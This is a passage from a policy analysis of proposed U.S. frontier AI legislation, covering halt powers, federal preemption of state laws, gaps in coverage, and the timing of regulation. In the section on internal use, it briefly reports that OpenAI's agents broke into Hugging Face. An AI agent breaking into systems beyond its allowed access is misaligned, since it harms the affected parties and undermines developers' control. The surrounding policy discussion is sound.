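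That last provision protects developers from a slow agency, but it also makes the rule weaker when the agency is short of staff. If the NSA can finish 12 reviews a year and developers submit 20 models, eight could go on sale without a completed review. Khan makes the same criticism of OpenAI's plan, which has a similar deadline and would not let the government's evaluators block a release even when they finish on time.

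Anthropic's draft bill would have a court decide whether to halt a model. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, the government could halt a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Only the Commerce Department could ask for a halt, and every other federal agency would lose the power to suspend a model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in these limits, having spent much of 2026 in court over the administration's treatment of it. The limits would also protect other developers from an official who used a safety power to settle a political quarrel. But requiring a court decision would slow a halt, because a judge needs evidence, and that evidence may come from a test that experts dispute.

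On 30 November, Dario Amodei proposed further measures. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), they include risk assessments before a company trains a model or uses it internally, and thresholds a developer must meet before advancing further. He also suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to build its successor. Some Democrats want stricter measures. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists.

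Neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's draft would let officials stop a release merely because a model had crossed a threshold in a shared method. Officials would also have to show that a catastrophe was imminent or near. A model that gave novices 20 points of uplift in a biology trial might cross the method's threshold and still be legal to sell.

### Federal law against state law

A federal law can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. The FRONTIER Act as introduced is close to a ceiling for the duties it covers. Its summary lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kinds of state law it targets. Trahan's November outline changes this to a floor, which would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force.

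Industry groups object that a floor leaves companies with different rules in different states. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, argued for a single national standard in a debate reported by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, saying that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most. His point is fair for consumer law in general but weaker here, because the frontier laws impose most of their duties on companies with revenue in the hundreds of millions. Those companies could also follow the strictest state's rules everywhere.

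The harder problem with a floor is deciding which law is "more protective". If Illinois requires a yearly audit and the federal law requires continuous assessment but less publication, lawyers could argue that either is more protective. Congress could reduce such disputes by requiring the laws to be compared one duty at a time, so that a state could keep a shorter deadline for incident reports even if federal law overrode its audit rule.

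The White House has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge them. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah Republican's bill that would have required public safety plans and incident reports. The bill passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the administration wrote that it was "categorically opposed". This suggests that a president could also resist a federal bill that has support from both parties.

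### What the laws would still miss

Developers abroad are the most obvious gap in a law's reach. A government can regulate a foreign company that sells to customers in its territory, but it will have much more trouble fining one that has no local office and gives its model away.

Another gap is internal use, the stage at which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. SB 53 requires large developers to cover internal use in their frameworks and to send the state summaries of its risks. The EU's duties depend on a developer placing a model on the European market, so a company that kept a model for its own research might avoid them. The NSA review in the Gottheimer bill comes before release, but that could still be months after the company's own staff and agents start using the model. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use most fully, since the Secretary could issue orders restricting it.

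No order can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, usefully distinguishes releasing a model's weights from selling access through the developer's servers. It lists releasing the weights as an example of a change that can require a new risk assessment and public report, even if the model was already on sale. But the report would not itself give anyone the power to stop the release.

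Size thresholds leave out some developers that could be dangerous. The FRONTIER Act's "large" category requires both high spending and revenue above $50 million. A start-up that spent $3 billion on a model and had no product would be exempt from the framework and audit requirements, although it could still receive an emergency order. California's revenue threshold has the same effect. Anthropic's June framework, which its draft bill builds on, avoids this by covering companies with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending.

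The computing threshold can also go out of date. Suppose a capability takes 4 × 10^26 operations today and better methods halve that figure every year. After two years it takes 10^26, and from then on a developer could build an equally dangerous model without being covered. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, but not lower them. Its sponsors evidently worried more about burdening harmless companies than about missing dangerous models. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes one sponsor, Scott Franklin, as saying that the bill targets only the "handful of companies" building the most powerful models. A rule that also covered any model matching a listed capability would close the gap, provided the list stayed short.

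### Legislate now or let practice settle?

The case for waiting is that the tests aren't ready. Khan notes that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI systems' progress in improving themselves, and that a law would need more certified assessors than now exist. Legal definitions take time too. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials had still not settled which incidents count. If Congress wrote today's biology benchmarks into a statute, developers could be passing an obsolete test for years.

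Waiting is also risky, because Congress is slow even when it wants to act. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, admits that it was hard to design good rules before AI's effects were visible, but argues that AI can change completely in the several years a law may take. Without a law, developers may not settle on good tests, because they settle on what they can all accept, and this gives the least willing developer a great deal of influence.

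A law can also leave the tests out of its text. The FRONTIER Act tells officials to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. It also requires them to revoke a verifier's licence if new technology makes its methods obsolete. These provisions address much of the worry that a law would lock in outdated tests, but they depend on the new office having people who can tell when a method is out of date. The LessWrong post *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office* lists the many jobs the bill gives that office, from licensing verifiers to reviewing every incident report, and criticises the bill for hardly describing the office itself.

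Flexible rules are easier for the largest developers to shape. OpenAI wants the government to develop its measurements with frontier developers, among others. Khan warns that a body free to revise its own standards is always open to influence from whoever knows most about the technology, and for now that is the companies. She recommends open consultation and a stated reason for each change. Officials could go further and pay outside researchers to try to break a proposed test before adopting it. Officials would still need help from the companies, which have the models, but outsiders would understand the test too.

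Khan's strongest point is that if Congress cancels state laws before the federal tests and assessors exist, there will be a period with neither. The FRONTIER Act would give developers a year after enactment to publish frameworks and hire auditors. If the override of state law took effect immediately, California could lose its power to enforce SB 53 during that year, with no federal duty in its place.

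So Congress should probably legislate now on what doesn't depend on mature tests. It could require developers to publish and follow a framework, report incidents, give assessors access and protect whistleblowers, and create a narrow emergency power to stop a model. Khan considers transparency rules the most ready because templates already exist. Mandatory thresholds could follow for each danger once independent teams testing the same model reliably reach the same result. State laws should stay in force until the federal system has completed its first round of audits. That would also give companies that want a single rulebook a reason to help build the federal system quickly.
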